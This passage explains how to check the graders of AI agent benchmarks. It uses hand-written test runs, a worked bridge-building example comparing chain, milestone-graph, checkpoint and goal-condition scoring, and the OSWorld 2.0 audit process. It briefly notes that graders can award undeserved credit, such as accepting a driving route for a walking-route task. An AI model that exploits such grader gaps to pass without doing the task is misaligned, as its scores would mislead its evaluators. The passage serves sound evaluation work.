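Before testing any agent, a scorer can find many of these faults by writing a few short runs by hand, as event logs or final states, and putting them through the grader. The task should be small enough that the scorer can list every valid order.

| Test run | Result from a sound score |
|---|---|
| every linearisation of the task | full marks for each |
| each alternative route | full marks for each |
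| a run that stops one step short | less than any finished run, and not a pass |
| a run that starts every branch and finishes none | no more than its most advanced branch would earn alone |
| the same runs after splitting one stage in two | no change, except for runs that stopped inside that stage |
| a run that does nothing | 0 |
| a finished run with its key result corrupted | not a pass |

If a rule forbids some order or route, such as making a repair before an inspection, the scorer should add a run that breaks the rule and check that the run fails.

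The bridge task illustrates the first four tests. Suppose the chain is "wood, iron, factory", and both the milestone graph and the checkpoints consist of wood, iron and a finished bridge of either kind. The only goal condition is having a bridge.

| Run | Chain | Milestone graph | Checkpoints with a bonus | Goal condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wood, iron, factory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| iron, wood, factory | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
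| wood, grass, toolshed | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| grass, wood, toolshed | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| wood, iron, then stops | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| wood, iron, grass, then stops | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The chain ranks an agent with no bridge above three of the four agents that built one. The milestone graph and the checkpoints accept both orders for the iron bridge, but they give a finished rope bridge the same score as a pile of materials. The goal condition passes all four tests but gives no partial credit, so an agent one step from a bridge gets the same score as one that did nothing.

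Adding grass to the checkpoints to accommodate the rope bridge makes the scoring worse. A run that finishes an iron bridge then passes three of the four checkpoints, as does a run that collects all three materials and stops. A better rule gives full marks whenever the final test passes. Otherwise, it calculates the share of stages completed on each route and awards half the highest share. All four finished runs then score 1 and both unfinished ones score 0.33. An unforeseen route also earns full marks if it produces a bridge, so the rule depends on the quality of the final test.

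The splitting test concerns unfinished runs, because a finished run scores 1 however many stages the list has. On the iron-bridge list, an agent with only wood and an agent with only iron should still score the same after the scorer splits "get wood" into two stages. The new stages therefore have to share the old stage's weight, as they would in a training reward. Lin and colleagues already do this within a subtask by dividing its one point among its steps. The milestone graph and the goal conditions use unweighted averages, so splitting an item gives that part of the task more weight.

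Handwritten runs cover only the solutions that somebody thought of. For each task in *OSWorld 2.0*, a coding agent writes tests for the grader, then two people complete the task independently. Several leading AI agents then attempt it, and their runs reveal solutions that the task's author did not expect. The reviewers look for undeserved credit as well as correct work that scores too low. For example, one task is to find the shortest walking route, but a grader that checks only the points along the way would also accept a driving route. The meeting task that Shi and colleagues criticise comes from this benchmark, so even a thorough audit can miss a valid solution. Scorers should keep reading a sample of the runs that receive very low or very high marks.
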